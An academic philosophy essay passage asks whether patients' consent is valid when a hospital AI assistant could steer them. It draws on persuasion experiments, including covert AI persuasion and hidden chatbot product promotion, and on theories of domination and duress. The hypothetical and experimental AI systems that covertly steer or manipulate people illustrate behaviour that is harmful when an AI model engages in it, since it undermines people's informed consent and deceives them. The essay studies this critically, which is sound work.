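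Hackenburg and colleagues then compared AI systems with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. In conversations about British policy, AI moved opinions by about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions by about 8 points more, although they had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and stood to win up to £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it could write. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

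In all of these experiments, people had agreed to a persuasive conversation, or at least to a conversation on a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that agreement. They gave 3,160 American voters an AI assistant for everyday use. For eight weeks, some people's assistants argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. This moved support for it by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. A single conversation openly about the subject moved support by 21 points.

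The hidden campaign failed mainly because the assistants had too few chances to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, 40% of the people whose assistants had the hidden instructions never saw it mentioned. This makes many fears about secret mass persuasion look exaggerated. But Ana's assistant would not have to wait for an opening, because its task is to raise the subject and get an answer. In that respect, her situation is closer to the single conversation than to the eight-week campaign.

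### Whether it helps to know the patient

The records case assumes that the assistant gains a lot by fitting its words to each patient, and the evidence for this is weak. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or the language model GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents were told the participant's age, gender, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, it persuaded people better than human opponents did. They also reported at first that GPT-4 was more persuasive with the details than without them, but they withdrew this finding in September 2026 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The estimate still favours the personalized version, but the difference is not statistically significant, and the groups were small.

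Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the Polish election experiment, Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in people's stated vote when the chatbot did not personalize its arguments. None of these systems had anything like a medical chart and a record of past conversations, which might reveal exactly what a patient fears. But the assistant's power to steer probably depends less on knowing Ana than the original story suggests, because it could win over some patients who would have refused by giving everyone the same one-sided case.

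### From opinions to consent

A shift in opinion is, by itself, weak evidence of how many people would change a refusal into a yes. Suppose that patients agree to share their records when their support for sharing is at least 50 on a 100-point scale, and that the assistant raises everyone's support by 13 points. If the 20 patients who would otherwise refuse are spread evenly between 0 and 50, about five of them will now agree. If they are all between 40 and 50, all of them will, and if they are all below 30, none will.

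Changing people's actions may take different methods from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to another website and entered their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people altogether, conversations with the chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign.

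Consenting is more like signing a petition than like holding an opinion, since people sign petitions on the spot, at someone's request, and hand over some personal details. The gains came mostly from people who already supported the cause. If the same is true of medical records, the assistant would mainly persuade patients who did not object to sharing them but would not otherwise have bothered. Some of the patients who did not sign at the rheumatology clinic may have been like this. A persuasive assistant could encourage them without misrepresenting anything, so some of the extra consents it obtained would not result from interference.

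The closest thing to a measure of acceptance comes from shopping. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive after the study. They had picked a fifth of the books at random to promote, so these books were no better than the rest. The share of people who chose a promoted book depended on what the chatbot did:

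| What the chatbot did | Chose a promoted book | Share of the other customers won over |
|---|---|---|
| Listed promoted books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | (comparison) |
| Promoted them actively | 61.2% | 47% |
| Promoted them and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% | 19% |

The last column is calculated as if promotion put nobody off. On that basis, promotion won over 47% of the customers who would have chosen something else (34.4 of the 73.2 in every hundred), and hidden promotion won over 19%. Few customers noticed either kind, and fewer than 15% reported any bias when the chatbot was hiding its purpose. Warning people and labelling the promoted books lowered the share who chose those books only from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not a significant change. This effect is much weaker than the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found when they showed people a chatbot's full instructions, perhaps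 because shoppers are used to "sponsored" labels.

Ana's assistant would have to hide its purpose to pass as neutral. If it did as well as the secretive bookseller, it would win over about four of the 20 patients who would otherwise refuse, and the consent rate would rise from 80% to 84%, not 95%. If it did as well as the more open bookseller, the rate would reach 89%. Even these figures may be too high, because people who want a free book seldom care much which one they get, while a patient may have a firm reason for not sharing her records. Nobody has yet run the experiment with patients and a real request for their data. Akbulut and colleagues included health among the subjects of their nine experiments, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, but found that results in one area did not carry over reliably to another.

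They also found that a model that used manipulative tactics more often was not consistently better at changing what people believed or did. Persuasion experiments measure a chatbot's total effect on people, including the effect of giving them good arguments and of prompting them to do what they already meant to do. Only part of that effect is interference. The assistant's power over Ana is therefore real but probably a good deal smaller than the three-in-four chance in the original story, and republicans who count only misrepresentation as interference should put it lower still.

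Consent can have effects that last after the opinion behind it has changed back. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations with AI, its effect on their opinions had shrunk from about 13 points to 2. In a separate experiment, AI got people to give much more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, it had no detectable effect on a new decision about giving, but people did not get back the money they had already given. Likewise, a patient whom the assistant had steered might return to her old opinion by the summer, but by then the hospital could have trained its system on her records.

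## Whether a yes given under an unused power to steer is valid consent

The hospital has a duty to leave Ana's records alone, and it may train its system on them only if her yes released it from that duty. In version 2, she said yes to an assistant that could have steered her but did not. The best argument that her yes was valid comes from an old debate about blame.

Most philosophers used to agree that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects this principle with everyday excuses such as "I had no choice". Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) argued that the principle is false. Suppose Black wants Jones to do something but prefers not to reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to decide,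 and he can tell which way the decision will go, perhaps from a twitch in Jones's face. If Jones were about to decide against him, Black would change the decision with a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct control of Jones's brain. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the act, but he seems to deserve as much praise or blame as if Black had been absent, because Black's readiness to intervene played no part in what he did.

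If Jones's act is his own, Ana's yes is surely hers, because she could have refused. The assistant would not have tried to change her answer, and it might have failed if it had tried. Jones had less freedom than Ana, since Black would certainly have stepped in and succeeded if Jones had been inclined to do something Black did not want.

Ana's case does not depend on the part of Frankfurt's argument that his critics reject. Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, thinks that nobody should ever have found that part persuasive. If Black acts only once Jones has begun to choose differently, then Jones could at least have begun to do so, which means he had an alternative. But Vihvelin agrees that John Wilkes Booth would be responsible for killing Lincoln even if someone had been waiting to force him to do it, because Booth made a choice that he could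 have avoided, as Ana did. Vihvelin also notes that a machine could play Black's part.

### Whether an idle intervener changes what people can do

Neil Levy raises a harder challenge in *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*. He argues that we cannot simply ignore interveners who do nothing, because their presence sometimes affects what a person is able to do.

Cova's *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual* describes one of Levy's examples. Jillian sees a child drowning. She swims well, but her phobia of deep water is stronger than she realizes, and on her own she would panic before reaching the child. Without her knowledge, a neurosurgeon has put a chip in her brain and will calm her if she decides to attempt the rescue. She doesn't, and the child drowns. Jillian seems to be to blame for the death, but without the surgeon she would not be, because she would have failed however hard she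 tried. Levy concludes that the surgeon gives her an ability without doing anything. If so, perhaps Black can take an ability away without intervening, and we cannot assume that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black.

Cova replies that the surgeon may change what Jillian fails to do without changing what kind of agent she is. Without him she fails only to try to save the child, whereas with him she fails to save the child. Cova also argues that Frankfurt's argument doesn't have to compare Jones with a Jones who is alone, because we can just ask whether Jones is responsible in the example. Cova put a similar story to 200 people, in which a device in a security guard's brain would have made him steal a car at midnight if he had not decided at that moment to steal it. Of the 179 who accepted that the guard could not have avoided the theft, 163 (91%) held him responsible.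 More than half of the 179 said they had not compared the story with one without the device, and 89% of them also held him responsible.

A survey cannot show that its respondents were right. Levy thinks that people discount interveners who never act because they wrongly assume that what a mind can do depends only on what is inside it. He renewed his criticism in *Countering Cova* (2014). *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, by Cova and Naar, addresses the charge of prejudice, and the dispute is still open.

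A small change to Levy's example suggests that version 2 doesn't depend on whether Levy's challenge succeeds. Suppose the surgeon could calm Jillian but has firmly decided not to. If she swam out, she would panic and the child would drown anyway, so a helper who is able but unwilling doesn't add to her abilities. If idle interveners can add or remove abilities, they seem to do so only when they are disposed to step in, and the assistant in version 2 was not. Levy's challenge would matter more for an assistant that tried to steer 90% of the patients who leaned toward no.

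### Responsible for the answer, but not free

Republicans can accept Frankfurt's verdict that Jones is responsible without giving up their view of freedom. Whether people are responsible for an act depends largely on why they did it, but their reasons don't settle whether they were socially free. If a slave with a kindly master gives half her bread to a beggar, she deserves the beggar's thanks. The gift is her own act even though her master could have stopped it, but she is still a slave.

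Liberals also have to separate responsibility from freedom. Under Kramer's definition, other people's dispositions can make someone unfree, and Black was disposed to take over Jones's mind if necessary. Jones was therefore unfree to do anything else, yet he is still responsible for what he did. So Frankfurt's example is no more of a problem for freedom as non-domination than for freedom as non-interference.

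It also leaves open whether Ana's yes was valid. If a seller lies about a house's roof, the buyer still signs deliberately and for his own reasons, but few people would say he has validly agreed to the sale. Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, compares two threats to the owner of a struggling club. In one case, a customer threatens to stop coming unless the owner lets him into the VIP area. In the other, he threatens to spread false rumours unless he is let in. Either would cost the club $1,000. The owner gives in both times, under the same pressure and just as voluntarily, but only the consent given to avoid the boycott is valid. To know whether consent is valid, we need to know whether the other party was entitled to get it in that way.

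### Duress without a threat

Dougherty thinks there can be duress without a threat. Suppose a man knows that he will lose his temper and smash a woman's glasses if she won't let him pinch her, and he warns her out of concern for her. Or suppose he says nothing, but a reliable friend tells her what he does to people who refuse. If she lets him pinch her to save her glasses, her consent is invalid either way. Dougherty argues that this is because consent is normally invalid when a person gives it only because someone has attached a penalty to refusing, and the person can legitimately complain about how the penalty changes their incentives.

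The penalty doesn't have to be real either. Dougherty (2020), in *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, considers people who give in to a bluff, or who are unsure what will happen if they refuse. Someone who dances because another person is pointing a gun at them is coerced whether or not the gun is loaded. Dougherty therefore defends the Subjective Principle, on which consent is invalid if three things are true:

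1. The person believes, or thinks there is some chance, that refusing would bring a penalty.
2. The penalty would be illegitimate, which means that imposing it would wrong the person.
3. This belief or suspicion causes the person to consent.

Under the second condition, ordinary pressure does not invalidate consent. An athlete who agrees to a drugs test because the coach will otherwise drop them from the team has consented validly, since the coach is allowed to drop them. Dougherty admits that the principle is hard on people who ask for consent in good faith without knowing that the other person is afraid.

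The principle divides the hospital patients' answers differently from the republican view. Suppose a patient who gets the fixed form of version 3 doesn't believe the line saying that refusal won't affect her care, and taps "yes" because she thinks her surgeon might hear about a refusal. Her consent is invalid, although nothing in the hospital could have steered her through that form. Ana, in version 2, feared no penalty, so the principle gives no reason to doubt her consent. What the weaker party believes can matter a great deal to consent, even when the stronger party would never do what she fears, but she cannot say yes out of fear of a power she has never heard of.

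### Steering and facts that would have changed the answer

Steering does not normally attach a penalty to refusing, so accounts of duress don't explain what is wrong with version 1. If the assistant misled Ana, accounts of deception are relevant instead. According to *How not to think about deceptive sex*, which argues against Dougherty, he holds that when someone deceives another person into sex by concealing a dealbreaker, the situation is morally the same as if the deceived person had given no valid consent. A dealbreaker is a fact that would have made the person refuse if they had known it.

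In version 1, 80 of every 95 patients would have agreed to the standard wording anyway. None of the facts it sets out was a dealbreaker for them, so under this test their consent is valid. The other 15 would have refused, and the consent of any whom the assistant misled is invalid. Patients like the grateful one, who knew exactly what she was agreeing to, would need a different ground for complaint. The hospital would hold up to 15 invalid consents in every 95 and could not tell which they were.

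Another of Frankfurt's examples suggests a stricter test, based on what actually moved the person to act. In it, Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty for not doing it. He would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his earlier decision, so Frankfurt thinks the threat does not affect his responsibility. The 80 patients are not quite like this Jones, because they had not made up their minds before the assistant spoke, and the only words that could have moved them were the fitted ones. Someone who applies this test may therefore doubt all 95 yeses.

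The test of dealbreakers seems better for deciding what the hospital may do with the records. A patient who would have agreed had she known all the facts has no strong reason to want her consent invalidated, even if she resents how the assistant got it. Whether the assistant treated her badly is a separate question, and all 95 may have the same complaint about that.

Under the test, one kind of patient's consent could still be invalid in version 2, even though the assistant misled nobody. Suppose Ana would never discuss her records with a system that was able to play on her fears, and the hospital had told her that its assistant could only read from a script. The hospital would then have deceived her about a dealbreaker, the unused power, so her consent would be invalid although nobody had steered her. If the hospital had merely not mentioned the power, the validity of her consent would depend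 on whether that silence counted as deception. In either case the fault would lie in what the hospital let her believe, so telling patients about the power would fix it, even if the assistant kept the power.

### Asking someone who depends on you

Employers, teachers and doctors often ask things of people they have power over. Suppose a lecturer asks two students if he may show recordings of their presentations to next year's class. One is flattered and agrees. The other agrees because she worries that refusing would hurt her mark, although the lecturer would never lower it. On the Subjective Principle, only the flattered student's consent is valid. Republicans would add that if nobody checks his marking, he has an uncontrolled power to penalize either student for refusing, so neither choice was fully free.

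The lecturer may be unable to tell the two students apart. An imbalance of power is therefore good evidence that consent may be invalid, even if it does not make consent invalid by itself. Some legal rules go further and presume that consent is doubtful where power is very unequal. The lecturer could ask for consent after the marks are final, or have a colleague ask without telling him who refused.

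The imbalance of power alone should not invalidate consent, because that rule would also invalidate too much consent that we ordinarily accept. Enoch (2024) describes a similar danger in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*. If every departure from perfect justice that helped to cause someone's consent counted as third-party coercion, many ordinary transactions would be suspect. Most people who sign a lease or take a job do so partly because of circumstances that a just society might not have put them in. Medicine would be the worst affected, because sick people depend on their doctors. If dependence invalidated consent, no surgeon could get valid consent from anyone who needed an operation.

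In *Civic Republican Medical Ethics*, Tom O'Shea worries about the power that medical staff hold over patients even if they never use it, such as vague emergency powers to treat people without their agreement. Clear rules about who may do what, and when, reduce this power and may also make patients less inclined to defer to staff in the hope of influencing their decisions. But O'Shea points out that if the people who write the rules are themselves unchecked, patients are then at the mercy of those people.

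O'Shea also discusses power over help. Staff may decide who gets priority for physical rehabilitation or a few more sessions of psychotherapy. Withholding these extras is not ordinarily interference, because the patient is no worse off than before. But if a patient badly needs the help and can't easily get it elsewhere, opposing the staff may feel very risky. In *Disability and Domination*, he writes that arbitrary power can produce "fearful uncertainty and servility", and he applies this to the institutions that deal with people who have mental disorders or cognitive disabilities.

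Suppose Ana is waiting to hear whether she will get extra physiotherapy when the assistant asks about her records. She may want to seem helpful. If she says yes because she suspects that a refusal would count against her, her consent is invalid on Dougherty's principle. If she would have said yes anyway, her consent may well be valid, but the people she is asking for physiotherapy can still decide as they please.

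O'Shea's remedies address the power staff hold over patients, not the validity of patients' consent. For example, he wants bodies like mental health tribunals to review what staff are able to do to patients as well as what they have done. He does not think republicans must remove every such power, since some are hard to separate from good care, and he would limit how much health is sacrificed to remove them. This approach seems right for a hospital, because declaring a dependent patient's consent invalid leaves her just as dependent and also unable to permit what she wants.

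### Agreeing to a master

Republicans have never thought that agreeing to domination ends it. Roman law is again the clearest example. The *Digest* recognizes that a free man over twenty may become a slave by letting someone sell him so that he can share the price. He became a slave by consent, but in law he is as much under a master's power as an enslaved prisoner of war.

Marriage used to work in a similar way. Nora, in *A Doll's House*, presumably said yes to Torvald at their wedding, and may have fully meant it. The law then gave him powers over her that she could not negotiate or revoke, so although she chose to marry him, she did not choose the terms.

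Consent has a smaller role in republican politics than in many liberal theories. The *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* (2018) explains that Pettit replaces consent with contestability as the mark of legitimate institutions. People must have procedures for registering objections and getting a reasonable response in due course. Being able to challenge a power protects people now, even if they consented to it long ago, when it was under different management or they were in a better mood.

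Pettit's story of the drinks cupboard shows that agreeing to someone's power can be harmless. A drinker gives a friend the key to the cupboard, and the friend insists on a day's notice before returning it because the drinker asked for that rule. According to Simpson, the friend would be dominating the drinker if he instead kept the key out of irritation, or even out of a kindly belief that the drinker was better off without it. The cupboard would be locked in either case, but the friend would now be deciding when it opened instead of following the drinker's instructions.

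Unlike the man who sold himself, the drinker set the terms of the arrangement and can end it, though not at once. An instant right to the key would defeat the purpose, but the drinker must be able to get it back on terms fixed beforehand. The slave's master may give any order he likes, and the slave can't end the arrangement even with notice.

The remaining difference is enforcement. In Pettit's story, it isn't clear what would happen if the friend broke the agreement. If only the friend's good character ensured the key's return, the drinker would be relying on good will, which republicans say is never enough. Presumably the drinker could call a locksmith or buy a bottle elsewhere, and handing over the key is safe partly because it opens only one cupboard. Without such a way out, the friend would have uncontrolled power over the drinker's choice from the day they took the key, even if they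 always kept to the terms.

Medicine has its own versions of the key. O'Shea recommends "crisis cards" for people who may have psychotic episodes. The card records what the patient and the care team have agreed about when staff will and won't interfere with what the patient does. Staff who restrained a patient demanding to leave might then still be following the patient's earlier instructions. For the card to work as the key does, staff who ignored it would have to answer to someone outside the team.

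In version 2, Ana has set no terms, and she can't end an arrangement she doesn't know about. Nothing would happen to the assistant if it started to steer her. But perhaps the hospital could fix this by asking her.

### Consenting to be steered

Suppose the assistant first asks Ana if it may use her chart to decide how to explain things to her, and she says yes. It then tailors its explanation to her worries, and she agrees to share her records. If she complains later, the hospital can point out that she gave the assistant permission to use her chart this way.

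The obvious reply is that the assistant could have steered that permission too. It might have said that patients find fitted explanations much easier to follow, and left out that such explanations also lead more patients to consent. If the assistant needed her permission to have power over her answer about records, it also needed her permission to have power over her answer about wording. It could ask for that permission as well, but it could also steer that answer, so each permission would require another.

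Someone who cares only about probabilities may find the extra questions useful. Suppose a patient would refuse every request if left to herself, and an assistant tries to steer each answer and succeeds three times in four. If it asks only about the records, it has a 75% chance of getting them. If it must first get her permission to tailor its wording to her, and uses the standard wording if she refuses, it has to succeed twice, and the chance falls to 56%. If it has to succeed ten times in a row, the chance is about 6%, though a real patient would probably stop reading by the fourth question. However, these figures assume that the attempts are independent. If the same trusting patients give way every time, the chance stays at 75% however many questions the assistant asks.

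For republicans the extra questions achieve even less, because each is another choice over which the assistant has uncontrolled power. The regress stops only when someone who can't steer the answer asks the question. The hospital might send Ana a printed letter, which she could read at home and discuss with her sister. But the hospital would also write the letter, so O'Shea's warning about unchecked rule-makers applies to it too. Patients' representatives could approve its wording in advance, which would end the regress after one step.

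Stopping the regress doesn't necessarily end the domination. Suppose the letter is perfectly fair and asks Ana to let the assistant use any wording it likes to get her agreement to future requests. She thinks it over for a week and signs, knowing what she is doing and without anyone having steered her. She has still done, on a small scale, what the Roman did when he shared the price. The assistant may now steer her however it likes, and she can't complain because she signed. The regress concerns how the hospital gets her permission, but even permission obtained without any steering can give away too much.

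Ana might sign a better letter. Some patients hate hearing about risks and ask their doctors not to dwell on them. She could tell the assistant to keep the risks to one sentence, never to mention her illness as a reason for agreeing, and to take a first no as final. She could also ask for a record of each conversation to go to someone outside the hospital who can cancel any consent obtained in breach of these terms. The assistant would then be choosing what to tell her, and how, on her instructions, much as the friend keeps the key on the drinker's instructions. It would not dominate her by leaving out things that other patients hear.

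### Four verdicts on Ana's yes

In version 2, Ana has signed no such letter and has only said yes. We can say at least four things about that yes, and they depend on different premises.

| Verdict | Premises that lead to it | What the hospital may do |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | An unused power to steer dominates, and only an undominated person can give valid consent | Nothing with her records, unless it asks again in a way that nobody can steer |
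| Valid without complaint | Only actual or likely interference makes a person less free, and this assistant was not at all likely to interfere | Use her records and keep the assistant as it is |
| Valid but dominated | Validity depends on how she came to say yes, and domination on the power that the other party held | Use her records, though she can object to the way it asks for consent |
| Valid only if revocable | A permission given under another's power lasts only while the giver can take it back | Use her records until she withdraws |

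The verdict "invalid" is the hardest to defend. Its second premise would invalidate most of what employees agree to at work and much of what patients agree to in hospital, which is Enoch's worry on a larger scale. The verdict would also be bad for Ana, who wants to share her records, because a power she has never heard of would stop her from giving the hospital permission to use them. Republicans object that her choice depended on the assistant's restraint, but taking the choice away from her altogether would be a strange remedy. The hospital could at least repair the damage easily by asking again with the fixed form, since the 80 patients who agreed to the standard wording would presumably agree to it again.

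A compromise view holds that Ana's yes is partly valid. *Consent under coercion* (2023) defends an account of partial validity for cases in which one person coerces another into doing something with a third. Dougherty, too, allows that consent may make an act less seriously wrong without making it permissible. But both ideas fit cases in which the person would have refused without pressure. Ana was under no pressure, and it is hard to say which part of her consent is missing.

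Liberals will call her consent valid, at least as far as her freedom is concerned, provided the assistant's restraint is as steady as the story says. If the assistant had tended to steer people who were going to refuse, liberals would call her less free. They might still call her consent valid if she had been inclined to agree from the start, for the reason Frankfurt gives about Jones. So even liberals sometimes have to say that a person consented validly without being entirely free.

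That makes "valid but dominated" less peculiar than it sounds, and two cases from Dougherty's work on duress support it. In the first, a bully threatens to smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. The bystander can't stop the bully, and the woman asks him to go ahead. She is plainly in the bully's power, but the bystander has her valid consent, because she really wants him to break the teapot in a situation that neither of them controls. In the second, a customer has promised a club owner never to make even a legitimate threat, but he threatens to take his money elsewhere and the owner gives in. The owner can complain about the broken promise, but the consent is still valid, because the complaint has nothing to do with how the threat changed the owner's incentives. Similarly, Ana can object that the hospital left her refusal at the mercy of its assistant, but that is no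 reason to think she didn't permit the use of her records.

Anyone who accepts the republican account of freedom should therefore describe Ana's consent as "valid but dominated" rather than "invalid". The hospital has her permission, but that does not settle whether it should go on asking patients in this way, just as Nora's wedding vows do not settle what marriage law should be.

The verdict "valid only if revocable" requires that Ana can take her yes back, which gives her another chance to decide. Otherwise, one answer given while the assistant had power over it permanently settles what happens to her records. Revocability would be too strong as a general condition on valid consent, because people validly agree to haircuts and kidney donations that nobody can reverse. A more modest condition is that they can change their minds until the act is done, as a customer can get up from the barber's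 chair halfway through.

Even the modest condition is hard to meet for medical records. Ana can stop the hospital from using her records in future, but removing their influence from a system already trained on them may be difficult or impossible, so she needs time to reconsider before training begins. She also needs a way to withdraw that the assistant doesn't control, because if she had to withdraw through the assistant, it would have another chance to change her mind.

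## Whether an AI system can dominate, and whether trained restraint removes the power

An assistant that took Ana's consent and would also handle any change of mind seems to have a good deal of power over her. But republicans hold that only agents can dominate, and it isn't obvious that software is an agent. If it isn't, then someone else dominated her in version 2, or nobody did. If it is, it still might not have had the power to steer her. The assistant kept to the standard wording because of how its developer had trained it, and that training might have removed the power to steer as well as the inclination.

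### Whether the assistant is an agent

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neo-republicans require a dominator to have a general ability to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs and desires, and republicans would presumably rather not have to settle that before deciding whether an AI system can dominate.

Pettit's 2026 paper gives a less demanding definition of an agent. A system is an agent if it can achieve some goal reliably, though not infallibly, as its surroundings vary, and if its representations of those surroundings guide it. The definition doesn't mention consciousness. The assistant in version 1 seems to meet it. Its goal is to get patients to agree, and it forms a picture of each patient's worries from her chart and changes its wording to fit. It fails with five patients in a hundred, but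 the definition allows for some failures. The assistant in version 2 has a different goal, to explain the request and record an answer, and it can do this with patients who ask all sorts of questions. The fixed form isn't an agent, because it does the same thing whoever is reading it.

Pettit also separates agents that make plans from agents that only follow them. A local council makes plans when it works out how to reduce whatever dangers arise on the roads, in the schools and on the beaches. The lifesavers it hires follow ready plans for a few situations, such as a swimmer caught in a current or one with cramp in deep water. But an agent that only follows plans can still dominate. Pettit says the lifesavers would dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

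So even a simple consent program could have power over Ana. If it holds four scripts, including one for anxious patients and one for grateful ones, and chooses among them after reading her chart, it can steer her, but only in the ways its developers prepared. A program with only the standard script has no plan for steering anyone. The assistant in version 2 is more like the council because it can write its own sentences, including a steering message that nobody had prepared. Republicans therefore can't excuse it on the ground that it has no plan for steering.

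Meeting Pettit's definition is probably not enough to make something a dominator, though. A guard dog meets it, since it keeps people out of a yard by watching where they go. A postman may be at the dog's mercy, but if he complains, he complains to the owner. The assistant is a harder case. It could discuss Ana's complaint with her, and if it can predict which wording would have persuaded her, it may even meet Pettit's condition that a dominator must know its own means. But she would still have to go to the hospital to get anything changed.

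Some philosophers think that software can't dominate at all. As Hamilton reports, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that government by algorithm could reduce domination because algorithms have no wills, leave officials less discretion in applying the law, and aren't affected by hunger or bad moods. This is plausible for a program that applies one published rule to every loan application, but less plausible for an assistant that has a great deal of discretion because it can choose its words for each patient. Sparks and Jayaram also insist that customers must be able to challenge a bank's decisions, since an algorithm with no will of its own might otherwise "simply transmit the will of its creators".

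### The people who can give it orders

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that if the rules built into an AI system could coerce its users, the primary coercer would be the person or organization that set the rules, not the AI. The same reasoning applies to domination. The hospital's managers can tell the assistant, in a single sentence, to get as many consents as possible. If they know what that instruction would achieve, and only their scruples keep them from giving it, the hospital dominates Ana whether or not the assistant is an agent.

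Suppose a plantation owner employs a gentle overseer who never punishes anyone. The slaves are lucky to have him, but his gentleness limits only what he does himself. The owner can still order him to be harsher, or dismiss him and hire someone else.

The developer, the company that built the assistant, has power too. It can retrain the assistant and send the new version to every hospital overnight. It may not be able to read Ana's chart, and would then need the hospital's help to tailor the wording to her. The hospital might need the developer's help to overcome the assistant's training. If both need help, neither could steer her with tailored wording on its own, and they would resemble Simpson's three masters, none of whom was strong enough to act alone. But two organizations with a contract, a support desk and a procedure for changing settings can easily coordinate, so they probably meet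 Lovett and Pettit's conditions for a capable team.

*Freedom in the Digital Age* applies the republican idea to AI systems in sectors such as healthcare, and considers direct and indirect end-users. Ana is a direct end-user. An indirect end-user might be a patient whose nurse reads the request aloud from a screen, in words the assistant picked for that patient. This patient is worse off than Ana in one respect, because she may not know that software was involved.

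### Domination without a dominator

Other republicans think it is a mistake to look only for a dominating party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the labour republican tradition, which held that workers who own no land, tools or materials have to find a boss, even if they can choose which one. Alex Gourevitch calls this structural domination. The entry also gives Yanis Varoufakis's example of some warehouses where software sets people's workloads and cuts the hours of those who miss its targets, or dismisses them. No human supervisor makes these decisions, and the workers typically can't contest them.

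A structural account of Ana's position would begin with conditions that existed well before she reached the consent screen. Perhaps most hospitals in her region rent their assistants from the same company, so going elsewhere wouldn't help her. Her own hospital may depend on that company for other software and be reluctant to challenge it. She may also have tapped "agree" on so many screens that she now does it without much thought. These conditions make patients easier to steer, even if nobody planned them. Most of them would remain if the hospital locked the assistant's wording.

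Lovett and Pettit accept that structures matter, but say that structures dominate people only in a derived sense, by helping particular agents dominate them. They also think that many people can share responsibility for domination. Northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act, the American law on returning escaped slaves, helped sustain slavery without owning anyone. On this view, the shared supplier and the habit of tapping "agree" help explain why the hospital and the developer have so much power over Ana. The two accounts disagree only about cases where no agent can use the structure against anyone. The warehouse is not such a case, because a firm installed the software and could replace it.

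Hamilton's examples of digital domination include cases with a clear dominator and cases without one. Facebook's users are in the power of identifiable people. Hamilton cites reports that the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected proposals to limit inflammatory posts because he feared they would hurt profits. Snapchat ranks its users' friendships, and a teenager may start treating friends differently to improve a ranking that was supposed to describe the friendships they already had. The company could at least change the ranking. But Hamilton also mentions academics who tailor their research to highly rated journals, and it is hard to say who dominates them. Universities, funders and authors all care about the ratings partly because the others do. If this is domination, it is structural, and republicans who think domination requires an agent would have to call it something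 else, such as a bad incentive.

People who dislike a platform can't always escape its power by leaving. Hamilton points out that many people need email and online documents for their work, and that those who do leave still live under politicians whom other users helped to elect. He accepts that recent research has eased some fears about how social media algorithms affect people's politics, but says that the power to influence people would compromise their freedom even if it were never used. He attributes this power sometimes to the algorithms and sometimes to the executives. The claim about executives is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether an algorithm has a will.

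Perhaps nobody is to blame for Ana's position. Pettit thinks people can complain of domination even then. They can address the complaint to a bystander who can put things right, such as the state.

### Restraint that counts as a check

Assuming for now that the assistant is an agent and that nobody will give it new orders, could its training free Ana from its power?

Pettit doesn't normally accept self-restraint as a check, because someone who thinks it wrong to interfere may still do it out of weakness or malice. Simpson calls the resulting principle the "Externally Controlled Will Requirement". It requires an outside check that removes the option of interfering, replaces it, or puts it "cognitively off the menu", in Pettit's phrase. Simpson notes that Pettit made an exception in a 2008 essay for internal restraints that disable the powerful party in the way a phobia does.

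A nurse who is terrified of needles couldn't inject a patient against his will even if she decided to, because her hands would shake too much to hold the syringe. A colleague who thinks such injections are wrong has never given one either, but she could start this afternoon if she changed her mind, because her principle only affects what she wants to do.

An assistant might likewise give Ana the standard wording because it is unwilling or unable to steer her, or because something prevents it from doing so. A phobia is a special kind of inability, so it has its own row in the table.

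| The assistant is | Why it keeps to the standard wording | What would happen if it came to want more consents | Does it have power over Ana's choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | It prefers to | It would steer her | Yes |
| Unable | It lacks the skill or the information | It would try, and fail | No |
| Disabled, as if by a phobia | Something in it blocks any steering message, whatever its goal | It would still use the standard wording | No, on Pettit's exception |
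| Prevented | A filter outside it lets nothing else through | The filter would stop it | No, but whoever runs the filter may |

Training could produce any of the first three, and Ana couldn't tell them apart. But people can test software in a way they can't test a kindly master, by telling a copy of the assistant to get as many consents as possible and watching what it does. If it starts steering patients at once, the original was merely unwilling. If it keeps to the standard wording, its restraint is more like a phobia. Even then, retraining might remove the block, just as therapy might cure the nurse.

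In practice the result would probably be a matter of degree. Suppose the copy, under these orders, tries to steer only two in a hundred patients who lean toward no. Attempts succeed three times in four, so such a patient has a 1.5% chance of being steered into consenting, compared with 75% for an assistant that obeys every time. Republicans should count this drop as a real loss of power, since both assistants have orders to get consents. Lovett and Pettit say that total protection is impossible, and that protecting a person always means making the powerful party less likely to interfere, whatever it wants.

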